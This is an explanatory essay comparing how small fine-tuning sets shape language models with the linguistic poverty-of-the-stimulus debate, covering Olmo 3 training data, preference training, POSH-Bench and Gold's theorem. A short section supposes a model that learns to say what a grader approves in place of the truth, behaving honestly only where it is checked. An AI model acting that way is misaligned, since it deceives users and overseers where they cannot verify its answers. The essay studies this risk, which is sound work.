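# What Small Fine-Tuning Sets Can Teach a Language Model, Judged by the Poverty-of-the-Stimulus Debate

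## How language models are trained, and what counts as a small fine-tuning set

A large language model starts out as a text predictor, a neural network trained on an enormous body of writing to guess what comes next. To turn it into an assistant, developers train it further on sample answers, judgments about answers, or both. This is called post-training. Researchers disagree about how much of an assistant's behavior comes from post-training and how much was already present in the text predictor.

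*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which a thousand examples were enough to turn a text predictor into a model that follows instructions well. A thousand examples cover only a tiny fraction of what users ask for. They might include a packing list for Iceland and a short account of the tides, yet the model can also help a user write a eulogy for a difficult uncle, in the same polite style. The examples may have taught the model a general way of answering, or the model may already have had it and the examples did little more than activate it. Linguists have long disputed a similar question about children, who hear a limited sample of speech and end up with a whole grammar.

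### From text predictor to assistant

Few developers publish what goes into each stage of training. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit, does so for its Olmo models, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the counts for the current family. *Introducing Olmo-core 3* (Wiggers, 2026) describes software for a next generation that Ai2 has yet to release. Olmo 3 is trained with pretraining, supervised learning, preference optimization and reinforcement learning, the same methods that *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) lists for recent systems generally.

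The table gives the sizes for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think, a version of Olmo 3 that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Parameters are a model's adjustable numbers, and a token is a word or a piece of one.

| Stage | What the model learns from | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The next token in ordinary documents | 5.9 trillion tokens |
| Midtraining | The next token in selected documents, many of them synthetic | 100 billion tokens |
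| Supervised fine-tuning | Answers to imitate | 2.27 million examples (45.4 billion tokens) |
| Preference training | Pairs of answers, a better and a worse | 150,000 pairs |
| Reinforcement learning | Scores for the model's own answers | 104,869 prompts |

Pretraining uses the principle of maximum likelihood, which *Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada, 2026) explains with a coin. If the coin lands heads 17 times in 20 tosses, the probability of that result is 1140 *p*¹⁷(1 − *p*)³, where *p* is the chance of heads. The best estimate of *p* is the value that maximizes this probability, 0.85. Pretraining does the same with billions of parameters in place of one *p*. An algorithm adjusts them slightly after each batch of text to make the actual next token more probable. The text itself contains the right continuation, so nobody has to label it. The result is a base model, which continues documents.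 Given a question, it may well produce more questions, because its training text includes lists of questions.

Midtraining keeps the same training signal but changes the documents. Ai2's mix for Olmo 3 leans toward mathematics, code and question answering. It also includes 1.45 million examples from Tülu 3, an earlier Ai2 fine-tuning set, and 14.8 million from Flan, a collection that recasts language benchmarks as instructions. So Olmo 3's base model has trained on millions of requests with answers before post-training begins. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) lists data in the fine-tuning style even earlier, in the pretraining mix of another open model. An experimenter who fine-tunes a recent base model on a thousand answers is therefore starting with a model that has already trained on similar examples, and some of what it seems to learn quickly may be something it learned before.

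Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce a good answer to a request, token by token. Every example shows the model what to do, so SFT has no way to mark an answer as wrong. Other language models, chiefly QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, wrote most of the answers in the SFT data for Olmo 3 Think, including the reasoning. About 1.6 million of the 2.27 million examples in that data deal with mathematics, science or code, and about 90,000 with safety.

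Preference training does. Each item contains a request and two answers, a better and a worse, so the model gets negative evidence (information that something is wrong) as well as positive. The usual method is direct preference optimization, or DPO. Write *x* for the request, *y*₍c₎ for the better answer, *y*₍r₎ for the worse one, π for the model in training and π₍ref₎ for a frozen copy of it from before this stage. Ai2's version of DPO maximizes the average, over all pairs, of

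$$\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_c|}\log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}-\frac{\beta}{|y_r|}\log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)$$

Here |*y*| is an answer's length in tokens, σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how closely the method keeps the model to its starting point. Training should increase the model's per-token preference for the better answer over the worse one, relative to that starting point.

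The contrast between a better and a worse answer carries information that the better answer alone does not. When Ettinger and colleagues trained an already fine-tuned Olmo to imitate answers from a strong model, Qwen3 32B, its average benchmark score fell from 70.3 to 64.5. When they paired such answers with bad ones from a model about a fiftieth of the size and applied DPO, the score instead rose to 72.9.

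In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers and receives scores for them. Ai2 sampled eight answers to each prompt. For mathematics, a program compared the result with the known solution and returned 1 or 0. For code, it ran tests. For open-ended chat, another language model gave a score between 0 and 1. Training then made an answer more probable if it scored above the average for its group of eight, and less probable if it scored below. The 7B Think run took 1,400 steps of 64 prompts each, or about 700,000 graded answers, and each grade was a single number with no indication of the reason for it.

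Post-training takes less time than producing the base model. For the larger Think model, which has 32 billion parameters, Ai2 took about 47 days to produce the base model and about nine to post-train it.

### Small sets, dense supervision and two kinds of sparse

A small fine-tuning set has roughly a hundred to a few thousand curated examples. At 750 tokens each, a thousand examples would equal about one eight-millionth of Olmo 3's pretraining text. Ai2's SFT set is more than two thousand times as large as those thousand examples, so Olmo 3 is not a case of small-set training. However, a large set can contain a small one. Ai2's includes 290 prompts about the model's identity, roughly one example in 8,000. Ai2 also filtered out material that mentioned other developers, so little remained to contradict those prompts.

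Dense supervision means examples or rewards that are numerous and varied enough to cover most kinds of situation in which developers want the behavior. The number of examples alone is a poor guide to this coverage. The largest block of Ai2's SFT set has 753,000 worked examples in mathematics but only about 47,000 distinct problems, because each problem appears sixteen times with different solutions.

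The word "sparse" covers two problems with training data that need different remedies. A set can be *scarce*, with too few examples to determine the answer. In Hanada's coin example, twenty tosses make 0.85 the best guess for the chance of heads, but anything from about 0.7 to 0.95 remains plausible. More tosses help, and with 170 heads in 200, the plausible range shrinks to roughly 0.8 to 0.9. A set can also be *ambiguous*, with every example fitting both the intended rule and some rival rule. More examples of the same kind don't resolve the ambiguity.

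Ai2 found something close to ambiguity in a very large set, its preference data for Olmo 3 Instruct, the version that answers without written reasoning. The better answer tended to be the longer one, and in a fifth of the unfiltered pairs the two answers differed by more than 500 tokens. Preferring the better answer therefore often meant preferring the longer one, and models trained on such pairs became long-winded. Ai2 filtered the chat and multi-turn pairs so that the two answers differed by no more than 100 tokens, even though this lowered scores on some mathematics tests at that stage. Because Ai2's post-training data is public, outsiders can also look for such faults. Ai2 reported in September 2026 that Goodfire, an interpretability company, had used the data to trace unwanted behavior to individual examples.

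### Truth or approval: an invented example

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a base model on twenty dialogues. In one, a user asks whether a shelf will hold a 60-kilogram aquarium, and the assistant says no and shows the calculation. In another, a user hopes to hear that her sonnet scans, and the assistant points to the line that doesn't. Elsewhere, the assistant admits that it doesn't know the answer. All twenty replies are true, and a well-informed grader has approved them.

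The dialogues fit the rule "tell the truth." They fit "say what the grader will approve" just as well. Philosophers call this situation underdetermination: the evidence leaves more than one hypothesis standing. In the terms of the coin, the twenty dialogues *D* are equally likely under both rules, so

$$\frac{P(\text{truth}\mid D)}{P(\text{approval}\mid D)}=\frac{P(D\mid \text{truth})}{P(D\mid \text{approval})}\times\frac{P(\text{truth})}{P(\text{approval})}=1\times\frac{P(\text{truth})}{P(\text{approval})}$$

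Training leaves the ratio between the probabilities of the two rules unchanged, and twenty thousand more dialogues with the same grader would not change it either. The equation is an idealization, because a neural network keeps no explicit list of rules with probabilities attached. Still, a perfect fit to the twenty dialogues gives no reason to expect one rule over the other.

The truth rule and the approval rule give different answers when the grader is wrong. Suppose the grader believes, as many people do, that an astronaut on the Moon can see the Great Wall of China, and a user asks whether this is true. The truth rule yields "no" and the approval rule yields "yes." A training dialogue that answers this question "no" is a *diagnostic example* because it fits the intended rule and contradicts a rival. One such example can distinguish the two rules, which twenty thousand examples where they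 agree could not. But someone other than the grader has to supply the "no." If the grader's approval decides which reply earns the reward, "yes" earns it, and the data then favor the approval rule. Olmo 3's training on open-ended chat, for example, used a judge model's score as the reward.

When several rules fit the data equally well, the learner's choice depends on its inductive bias, which is its preference for some rules over others. The same is true of curve fitting. Hanada introduces machine learning with a straight line through one set of points and a cubic through another. Both kinds of curve may fit a small set of points, and they can then diverge widely beyond the last point. In a language model, the bias comes from the network's design, the training algorithm and, by the time fine-tuning begins, everything the model retains from pretraining.

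De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, measured such a choice using a deliberately trivial behavior. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on mathematics problems with the final answer in a box. The examples fit both "always box the final answer" and "box the final answer in mathematics." On other requests, such as gift advice or technical instructions, the model boxed only 10.3% of its answers, so it had mostly followed the narrower rule. When each training answer began with a sentence stating the general policy, the figure rose to 94.5%. The policy statement may not explain the whole increase, because a filler sentence that never mentions boxes raised the figure to 62.5%, and the researchers don't know why. Even so, training on the same boxed answers could produce almost no transfer or nearly complete transfer.

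### Which behaviors count as alignment-relevant

Alignment researchers care about behaviors for which the wrong rule does damage, whereas a missing box harms nobody. One such behavior is honesty, which includes admitting ignorance and mistakes. Another is refusing requests that would help someone do serious harm, without also refusing innocent requests that look similar. A third is accepting correction, which means letting the people responsible for the model stop, change or retrain it. A fourth is behaving well in long autonomous tasks, where the model works through many steps with software tools and little supervision.

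For all of these, good conduct on the training examples is weak evidence. Developers can inspect and fix those examples, but they cannot write one for every request that a widely used model will meet. Some of the highest-stakes situations are also hard to stage, such as a real opportunity to hide a serious error from someone who would never find out. In the invented example, the truth rule and the approval rule produce identical replies wherever a competent grader is checking. They differ only where nobody can check and people have to rely on the model's honesty.

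Long tasks are also hard to cover with examples, because each action changes the situation the model faces next, and a long enough sequence leads to a situation that no example covers. Ai2's tool-use data for Olmo 3 Instruct contain about 229,000 recorded sequences of actions, and in about 200,000 of them a language model made up the tools' responses. Ai2's lists of training sources have no separate category for accepting correction.

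Refusal does have its own training data, but the number of examples predicts little about how well a model scores on safety. The SFT sets contain about 90,000 safety examples for the 7B Think model and about 110,000 for the 7B Instruct model. After SFT, Think scored 65.8 on Ai2's safety tests and Instruct scored 89.5. Part of the gap may arise because Ai2 built Instruct on top of the Think model's SFT stage, so Instruct had trained on both sets. When Ai2 later ran RL for longer on the 32B Think model, using prompts for mathematics, code, precise instructions and general chat, its safety score rose from 68.8 to 83.6. Some of the chat prompts came from Tülu 3, which includes safety material, so the gain may not have come entirely from training on other subjects. Google's Gemini models seem to differ. De la Fuente and Conmy cite Engels and colleagues (2026), who traced many of those models'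 safety-relevant properties to pretraining plus SFT rather than to later RL.

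## The poverty-of-the-stimulus argument and the replies to it

The dispute about children goes back to the linguist Noam Chomsky, who coined the phrase "poverty of the stimulus" in 1980. He argued that children know things about their language that they could not have learned from the speech around them, so part of that knowledge must come from the children themselves. In *The Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus*, Lasnik and Lidz (2016) argue more generally that our experience is far from enough to determine what we know, and that our biology accounts for much of the rest. Linguistic nativists hold that children are born with some knowledge specific to language, while empiricists hold that general ways of learning, applied to what children hear, are enough.

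### Which auxiliary moves to the front

English makes yes/no questions by moving an auxiliary verb, a word like *is*, *can* or *will*, to the front of the sentence. "The dog is hungry" becomes "Is the dog hungry?" A child who hears many such questions could conclude that the first auxiliary moves. She could also conclude that the auxiliary of the main clause moves. In short sentences the two rules produce the same question. They come apart when the subject has a clause inside it, as in an example of Chomsky's from 1971 that Pullum and Scholz (2002), in *Empirical assessment of stimulus poverty arguments*, reproduce:

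- Statement: The dog that is in the corner is hungry.
- Moving the main clause's auxiliary: Is the dog that is in the corner hungry?
- Moving the first auxiliary: \*Is the dog that in the corner is hungry?

The asterisk marks a sentence that speakers reject. To form the question correctly, the child has to treat "the dog that is in the corner" as a single phrase and skip the auxiliary inside it, however long the phrase gets. Linguists call a rule that depends on phrases in this way structure-dependent. The first-auxiliary rule uses only word order, which arguably makes it simpler. Legate and Yang (2002), in *Empirical re-assessment of stimulus poverty arguments*, also list the rival rule "front the last auxiliary" and, to show that the possible rivals are endless, a rule that fronts the auxiliary whose position in the sentence is a prime number.

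Simple questions are therefore ambiguous, like the twenty dialogues that fitted both truth and approval, and hearing more simple questions would not help a child choose between the possible rules. Yet children do seem to choose the same rule.

Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, lay out the reasoning in steps, which in slightly shortened form run as follows:

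1. A learner has to find the correct rule *h*₀ among the candidates *H* = {*h*₀, *h*₁, …, *h*ₙ}.
2. The input is finite, noisy and sometimes misleading, and it leaves most of the candidates standing.
3. Learners reliably arrive at *h*₀ all the same.
4. It is not obvious how a purely general learning procedure could pick out *h*₀ from such input.
5. So learners must have biases specific to language that guide them toward *h*₀.

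### Some bias, a bias about language, an innate bias

If the input fits more than one rule and learners still acquire the right one, they must have some inductive bias, because the input alone could not have decided between the rules. But the conclusion in the list above is that this bias is specific to language, and nativists usually add that it is innate. Neither claim follows from those two premises.

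Pullum and Scholz's own reconstruction shows where the extra content comes in. It starts from the premise that infants learn their first language either by generalizing from experience, with the methods they use for everything else, or with the help of inborn information about language. If the first way can't explain what children know, only the second remains. Pullum and Scholz accept this choice for the sake of argument, but note that it may be a false one.

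There are at least two replies to the argument. First, the child's bias can be innate but not specific to language. It could be a general preference for short descriptions, or a habit of grouping things into nested units, which is as useful for planning a meal as for parsing a sentence. Second, the child can learn a bias about language from other sentences. She may notice from thousands of them that "the dog that is in the corner" behaves as a unit, since "it" can take its place. She then has a reason to expect the rule for forming questions to treat the phrase as a unit too.

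Perfors, Tenenbaum and Regier (2011) defend the general kind of bias. They gave an idealized statistical learner a choice between flat and hierarchical grammars, and a hierarchical grammar offered the best trade-off between simplicity and fit to child-directed speech. *Language Models Generalize to Human-like Word Order Preferences* (Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld, 2026) cites this work for the position that general biases are enough to learn structure-based rules from indirect evidence. The learner could already represent hierarchical grammars, which a nativist may regard as a large head start. However, it was not instructed to prefer them, and Chomsky thought a child must be born with that preference.

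Pullum and Scholz call it a platitude that people have some predisposition to learn language. For them the issue is whether a full description of that predisposition would include facts about human languages that could have been otherwise.

### How often children hear a deciding sentence

Chomsky claimed that a person might go through much or all of life without encountering a sentence that distinguishes the two auxiliary rules. Pullum and Scholz thought that nobody had checked this. They say a defender of the argument must describe what children know, identify the sentences that could have taught it to them, and show that a learner relying on experience would need those sentences, that children don't hear them, and that children do acquire the knowledge. For the auxiliary rule, they dispute only the claim that children don't hear the sentences.

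Deciding sentences are easy to find. Pullum and Scholz cite Geoffrey Sampson's example from William Blake's "The Tyger," a poem many English children know: "Did He who made the lamb make thee?" In a corpus of *Wall Street Journal* text, they found five deciding sentences among the first 500 they examined. They also found three in a single recorded session between a small girl called Nina and the adults around her, including "Where's the other dolly that was in here?" Sampson (2002), in *Exploring the richness of the stimulus*, considers it common sense that people's languages reflect the samples they hear, and says he does not understand why some linguists doubt it.

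Legate and Yang replied that a few examples prove little unless they are enough to learn from. They went through all 56 of the Nina files and found 14 deciding sentences among 46,499, including the three that Pullum and Scholz had reported. The recordings of another child, Adam, had four in 20,372. All 18 were questions with words like *where* or *what*, not yes/no questions.

How many would be enough? Nobody knows, so Legate and Yang looked for a yardstick in another choice that children settle at about the same age. English-speaking children stop leaving out subjects ("want cookie") at around three. By a common account, the sentences that teach them to stop are those with an empty *there*, as in "there's a cat," and these made up 140 of 11,214 adult sentences, or about 1.2%. Deciding sentences for the auxiliary rule made up 0.03% of the Nina corpus, a fortieth of that. (The figure Legate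 and Yang print, 0.068%, is the share of questions only, while the 1.2% is a share of all sentences.)

This is good evidence that the sentences are rare in speech to children, but it is harder to say whether they are too rare to learn from. Yang and colleagues built a broader corpus that includes film subtitles and children's stories, and put the share at 0.22%. By a low estimate, a child hears 10 million words by age five. At eight words a sentence, that would include about 2,750 deciding sentences at Yang and colleagues' rate and about 375 at the Nina rate. Hundreds of examples may well be enough for some learners. Legate and Yang's yardstick also works only if nothing besides the deciding sentences bears on the choice, and later work has challenged that assumption the most.

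Even a steady supply of deciding sentences would not by itself rule out every wrong rule. "Is the dog that is in the corner hungry?" shows that the main auxiliary may move, but it doesn't show that the other auxiliary must stay in place. Pullum and Scholz credit the linguist Robert Freidin with the point that a rule letting any auxiliary move fits every correct question a child will ever hear. To exclude that rule, the child needs negative evidence or some way of doing without it, a problem that learning theorists have studied since Gold's theorem of 1967.

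### What children get right

The evidence that children succeed comes mainly from Crain and Nakayama (1987), who had children between three and almost six put questions to a character called Jabba. One instruction was to ask whether the boy who is watching Mickey Mouse is happy. Legate and Yang report that no child made the mistake the first-auxiliary rule predicts, which is to move the first auxiliary out of its clause. But the children made other mistakes, and the younger ones usually got the questions wrong. Yang and colleagues give the accuracy in the same experiment as 38% for the younger children, up to about four and a half, and 80% for the older ones.

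The experiment does answer an objection from Pullum and Scholz. If deciding sentences are so rare that a child may never hear one, then a speaker with the wrong rule may never have occasion to say one, and nobody would notice the error. Chomsky's rarity claim, taken at full strength, would then undermine the claim that everybody learns the right rule. Crain and Nakayama avoided this problem by deliberately creating occasions for saying such sentences.

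The evidence from second-language learners is a little less clear-cut. Pullum and Scholz describe a study by Otsu and Naoi of eleven Japanese teenagers who had learned simple English questions but not yet relative clauses. One of them made the supposedly impossible error, and three avoided such sentences. A nativist can answer that the inborn rule guides only a first language, but this makes the theory narrower.

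### Evidence that bears on a rule indirectly

Pullum and Scholz did not challenge the premise that a child could not learn the auxiliary rule without the deciding sentences. Much of the later work disputes that premise.

Linguists distinguish direct from indirect evidence, as well as positive from negative. Direct evidence bears on the rule itself, while indirect evidence requires an inference from context or from related patterns. "Is the dog that is in the corner hungry?" is direct positive evidence for the main-auxiliary rule. It is also a diagnostic example, because it contradicts the first-auxiliary rule. "The dog that is in the corner barked" is at most indirect evidence, because it contains no question but helps a learner find out where subjects end.

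Reali and Christiansen (2005), in *Uncovering the Richness of the Stimulus*, looked for indirect evidence in the statistics of short word sequences. Of the two candidate questions about the dog, the wrong one contains "that in," which is far less common in English than the "that is" in the right one. A learner that tracked only such sequences would tend to favor the right question, even with no concept of a clause. Reali and Christiansen concluded that child-directed speech holds enough information of this sort to tell the good questions from the bad. Yang and colleagues, however, cite Kam and colleagues (2008) for the finding that such learners fail on other types of sentence, and they describe the success of the early statistical models, including that of Perfors and colleagues, as surface-level.

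Neural networks allow a more direct test because the experimenter controls every sentence the learner receives. McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020) trained networks to turn statements into questions using only examples that fitted both auxiliary rules, then tested them on sentences where the rules disagree. Networks with a tree structure built in tended to follow the structural rule. Yang and colleagues count this among several studies in which networks without an explicit structural bias failed. These results seemed at the time to favor the nativists. But the networks in these studies had a narrow task, and later models that predict the next word have done better.

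### POSH-Bench

Yang and colleagues built POSH-Bench in 2026 to test such models on several classic cases at once, with roughly as much text as a child hears. It covers four phenomena, with 4,500 pairs of sentences in nine subcategories:

- Questions: "Will the man who did read the book leave?" against "\*Did the man who read the book will leave?"
- Islands, which are phrases that a question word cannot move out of: "Who did he trust after seeing Jack?" against "\*Who did he trust Jack after seeing?"
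- Binding, which ties a reflexive to a noun in its own clause: "The boy said the girl likes herself" against "\*The boy said the girl likes himself."
- *Wanna*: "When do you wanna laugh?" against "\*Who do you wanna laugh?" The second fails because *who* started out between *want* and *to*.

The training corpora have 10, 30, 50 and 100 million words. In the three smaller ones, about three quarters of the text is transcribed speech, including speech to children, and the rest comes from simple written sources such as children's stories. For those three sizes, Yang and colleagues made one version without any direct positive evidence for the phenomena and another with such sentences restored at their natural rate, about 0.2% for questions and 0.07% for binding. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, an older type called an LSTM, and a 5-gram model,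 which predicts each word from the previous four. A model scores a point when it assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a pair, so guessing scores 50% on average.

The table gives the transformers' scores in percent, averaged over three training runs.

| Phenomenon | 10M words, no direct evidence | 10M, evidence restored | 50M, no direct evidence | 50M, evidence restored | 100M, unfiltered |
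|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islands | 68.2 | 67.9 | 72.2 | 76.2 | 81.5 |
| Questions | 55.7 | 55.0 | 53.8 | 54.1 | 51.9 |
| Binding | 52.8 | 53.4 | 65.1 | 62.1 | 73.1 |
| *Wanna* | 77.7 | 64.9 | 84.9 | 75.2 | 92.1 |

All four scores in the first column are statistically above chance, and Yang and colleagues conclude that transformers can extract hierarchical regularities from indirect evidence alone. That seems fair for islands, but the 52.8% on binding is very weak evidence. The result on questions, the case that started the debate, deserves more suspicion because the 5-gram model scored 60.7% on them after training on the same corpus. It also scored 77.4% on *wanna*, level with the transformer. A model that uses only the previous four words cannot represent a clause longer than a few words, so above-chance scores at this level can come from local word patterns of the kind Reali and Christiansen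 described.

Restoring the direct evidence made little difference. At 10 million words, the average over the four phenomena fell slightly, from 63.6% to 60.3%, mostly because of *wanna*. The corpora contain no direct positive evidence about *wanna*, so there was none to restore. Yang and colleagues suggest that the drop was a side effect of the filtering, which removed so many ordinary questions that those with *wanna* made up a larger share of the rest. Results for *wanna* also varied widely across the three training runs. The safest reading is that, at these sizes, deciding sentences that made up a few hundredths or tenths of a percent of the data had little effect on these models.

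More text helped with everything except questions. At 100 million words, the transformers scored 51.9% on questions, statistically indistinguishable from guessing. They had the most trouble when the subject contained an object relative clause ("the man who the boy did see"). Transformers trained on the same amount of Wikipedia reached 60.4%, although the child-like text did better in Yang and colleagues' overall analysis. GPT-2, an older model of the same design that OpenAI trained on 40 gigabytes of text, reached 78.7%. GPT-5.4 scores above 90% on all nine subcategories. So a transformer can learn the pattern, but it seems to need far more text than a child gets.

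Yang and colleagues also built in some of the biases that linguists and psychologists have proposed. They first trained one group of models on strings of nested brackets to encourage a bias toward hierarchy. In a second group, they steered attention along the grammatical structure of each sentence. They gave a third group a strong preference for recent words that faded during training, to imitate a child's growing memory. The models with steered attention did best on broad grammar tests. On POSH-Bench the gains were smaller and uneven. Steered attention helped with binding and questions, and combining bracket training with the recency preference helped with islands. No single bias closed the gap to children on all four phenomena.

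The gap can be measured only roughly, because children act out sentences or answer questions about them, while models are tested by comparing the probabilities they assign. In the studies that Yang and colleagues collect, children's scores on binding rise from 57.5% to 89.4% between ages four and six, and their scores on one kind of island rise from 55.3% to 92.5% between three and five.

### What a network can show about a child

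If a network with no built-in grammar learned these rules from a child's input, the claim that learners *must* have inborn grammar would be false. The network would still have some bias, because every architecture and training method does, and children might learn differently. POSH-Bench reports partial success at such learning for islands and very little for questions.

Networks' failures are harder to interpret. Lan, Chemla and Katzir argue that networks still miss things people know, in a paper on language models and the poverty of the stimulus for *Linguistic Inquiry*. Yang and colleagues single out the paper's results on exceptions to the island rules. In "Which letter did you burn without reading?", the object of "reading" is missing inside an island. The sentence is still grammatical because "burn" is missing the same object outside the island. Linguists call the gap after "reading"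 parasitic. "What did Ann cook and Ben eat?" is grammatical for a related reason, since "what" is the object of both verbs. Networks that had learned the basic island pattern showed no sensitivity to such exceptions. Lan and colleagues reason that if people learn the exceptions from the data and a learner without linguistic biases doesn't, then people have linguistic biases.

That argument works only if the network is a fair stand-in for an unbiased general learner, and it may be a poor one. The failure still counts against the looser claim that language models have already refuted Chomsky.

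Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning*, raise doubts that affect both sides of the debate. In the studies they review, models go through the corpus three to ten times, whereas a child hears each sentence once. The organizers of BabyLM, a yearly contest to train models on child-sized corpora, replied that people can return to what they remember, but Bazin and colleagues find this reply unsupported. Researchers also disagree about what makes a corpus child-like. One winning BabyLM entry trained on text with only about 10% child-directed speech, and another used none. Bazin and colleagues also report an objection to testing models on pairs of sentences, which is that people can judge a sentence without a nearly identical one to compare it with, so the models face an easier task.

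### Taking sentences out of the training text

One way to test whether a language model needs direct evidence for a grammatical pattern is to remove that evidence from the corpus and train again, a method called filtered-corpus training. Patil and colleagues (2024) removed the direct evidence for a range of grammatical phenomena, one at a time, from a Wikipedia corpus of 83 million words. In most cases performance dropped only modestly. Misra and Mahowald (2024) studied the rare construction in "a beautiful five days," where a singular *a* precedes a plural noun. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) recounts that they removed it from a corpus of 100 million words, in some versions along with related constructions, and tested models on new instances. The models still preferred the correct form, with help from more common related constructions such as "a few days."

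Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld came closest to reproducing the conditions of the classic argument. English speakers say "two fluffy dogs," not "fluffy two dogs." The researchers went through 100 million tokens of Wikipedia and broke up every noun phrase with several modifiers, so that a model would see "two dogs" and "fluffy dogs" but no phrase that revealed the order. Models of three sizes still preferred the English order in 70% to 76% of test cases, the smallest model most often. Adults who learn miniature artificial languages under similar conditions show the same general preference. Linguists had taken this as a sign of a human bias, but the models' results make it look less distinctively human. People show the strongest preference with a demonstrative and an adjective ("these fluffy dogs"), while the models show it with a demonstrative and a number ("these two dogs"), so two learners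 can reach the same order through different biases.

In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) set out to find every sentence that had taught a model each of 15 phenomena, which none of the studies above attempted. They used influence functions, a method that estimates how much each training sentence contributed to a given behavior in a trained model. For each phenomenon, they set aside the direct evidence, took the 60,000 most influential sentences that remained (about 2.5% of the corpus) and retrained without them. Accuracy fell a median of about 12 points further, and in one case 44 points further, than when they removed 60,000 random sentences of similar length and vocabulary. Removing the indirect evidence for a different phenomenon lowered accuracy by a median of only 0.3 points, so the influential sentences were not just useful in general.

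The influential sentences are unremarkable. In one test pair for binding, "a lot of patients who can sell some couch didn't investigate" ends with either *themselves* or *itself*. One influential sentence for binding is "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves," which has a reflexive that agrees with its subject but no relative clause between them. Such indirect evidence contained part of the target structure at a median of 4.7 times the rate of random sentences. Direct evidence made up a median of under 6% of the 60,000 most influential sentences. Dai and colleagues did not check by hand how much direct evidence had slipped past their filters. The largest losses also tended to occur where the models had barely learned the rule in the first place.

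Two other studies support the opposite conclusion. Oba, Oseki and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?*, added invented words to the training text. A model saw a new word either in the same sentence later used as the test or in a sentence with a different structure that still revealed, for example, the word's gender. Models learned from the identical sentences but mostly failed to learn from the indirect ones.

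The larger challenge came in November 2026, when Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues repeated the filtering in *Under the Influence* with up to 5.6 billion tokens, dozens of times more than the earlier studies. At their two largest sizes, removing the direct evidence lowered accuracy to around chance or below for three of four phenomena. The exception was a rule about *there* ("there are few cars" but not "there are all cars"), where Sindlinger and colleagues suspect that their filter missed some sentences. The clearest drop was for words like *any* and *anymore*, which normally need a negation or a question around them. The largest model scored 86% on these with the full corpus and 54% without the direct evidence. The island result is weaker evidence, because even with the full corpus the largest model scored only 58.7% and the next smaller one was below chance. They trained each model only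 once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

The studies conflict less than they seem to, because they define "direct evidence" differently. Yang and colleagues counted only sentences that decide between rival rules. Their filtering also removed many ordinary questions, but others remained. Sindlinger and colleagues removed every sentence in which their filters detected the phenomenon, and they deliberately chose phenomena tied to particular words or rare sentence types. A model that has rarely seen *anymore* in its usual contexts has little evidence to learn from. For "a beautiful five days," there is much more evidence if the model has often seen "five days" and "a few days." Related sentences can apparently substitute for missing ones when they contain the right pieces and the learner only has to combine them.

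No grammatical sentence shows what a language forbids. Leong and Linzen (2024), in *Manipulating language models' training data to study syntactic constraint learning*, studied verbs that resist the passive. For example, "the meeting lasted an hour" is acceptable, but "an hour was lasted by the meeting" is not. Models trained on 100 million words agreed with people about such verbs to a considerable extent. Leong and Linzen also altered the training text. Changing how often a verb appeared in the active compared with the passive clearly affected what the models accepted, while changing the verb's apparent meaning had a less consistent effect.

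A learner can thus infer that a form is not allowed from its absence, provided the form had enough chances to occur. Suppose that verbs of some type normally occur in the passive 5% of the time. A verb of this type has a 36% chance of never appearing in the passive across 20 uses (0.95²⁰). Across 200 uses, the chance falls to about 1 in 28,000. Many verbs appear that often in a corpus of 100 million words, but few patterns do in a thousand curated examples.

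## Learning from few examples: formal results and the case of moral rules

A learner who takes a form's absence as a sign that it is not allowed assumes that speakers would have used the form if they could. In 1967 the learning theorist E. Mark Gold worked out what a learner can achieve without any such assumption. His result is discouraging, but much of the difficulty disappears when the examples are drawn at random or chosen by a helpful teacher.

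### Gold's theorem

Gold treated a language as a set of sentences. The learner receives sentences from the language one at a time and guesses a language after each. The sentences may come in any order and may repeat, but every sentence of the language must eventually appear, and no sentence from outside it may appear. *Formal Learning Theory Kernel*, a collection of definitions and proofs, uses the standard name for such a sequence, a *text*. The learner succeeds on a language if, for every text of that language, all its guesses are correct from some point on. It learns a class of languages if it succeeds on every language in the class.

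Gold proved that no learner can learn a class that contains all finite languages and at least one infinite one. Johnson (2004), in *Gold’s Theorem and Cognitive Science*, gives a short proof, which needs only an endless chain of languages, each contained in the next, and one more language that combines them all. The phrases "very good," "very very good" and so on supply such a chain. Let *L*₁ contain only the first phrase, *L*₂ the first two, and so on, and let *L*∞ contain all of them. An adversary can defeat any learner as follows:

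1. Repeat "very good" until the learner guesses *L*₁. A learner that never does so has failed on *L*₁, because "very good" repeated forever is a text for it.
2. Add "very very good" and repeat the two phrases until the learner guesses *L*₂.
3. Continue in the same way with *L*₃, *L*₄ and the rest.

If the learner gets stuck at some stage, the adversary keeps repeating the phrases of that stage, and the learner fails on a finite language. If it never gets stuck, every phrase of *L*∞ eventually appears, so the whole sequence is a text for *L*∞. But the learner changes its guess infinitely often, so it fails on *L*∞.

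A learner that always guesses only the phrases it has heard will succeed on every finite language but never arrive at *L*∞. If it instead jumps to *L*∞ after five different phrases, and the language has only those five, it will be wrong forever because no later phrase can contradict the guess. Freidin's rule, which lets any English auxiliary move, is too general in the same way.

Explicit negative evidence removes the difficulty. Suppose the learner receives every possible phrase, each marked as belonging to the language or not. Learning theorists call this source of data an *informant*. The learner can guess *L*∞ until a phrase with some number of "very"s is marked wrong, and from then on guess the language containing only the phrases marked right so far. This works for *L*∞ and for every finite language.

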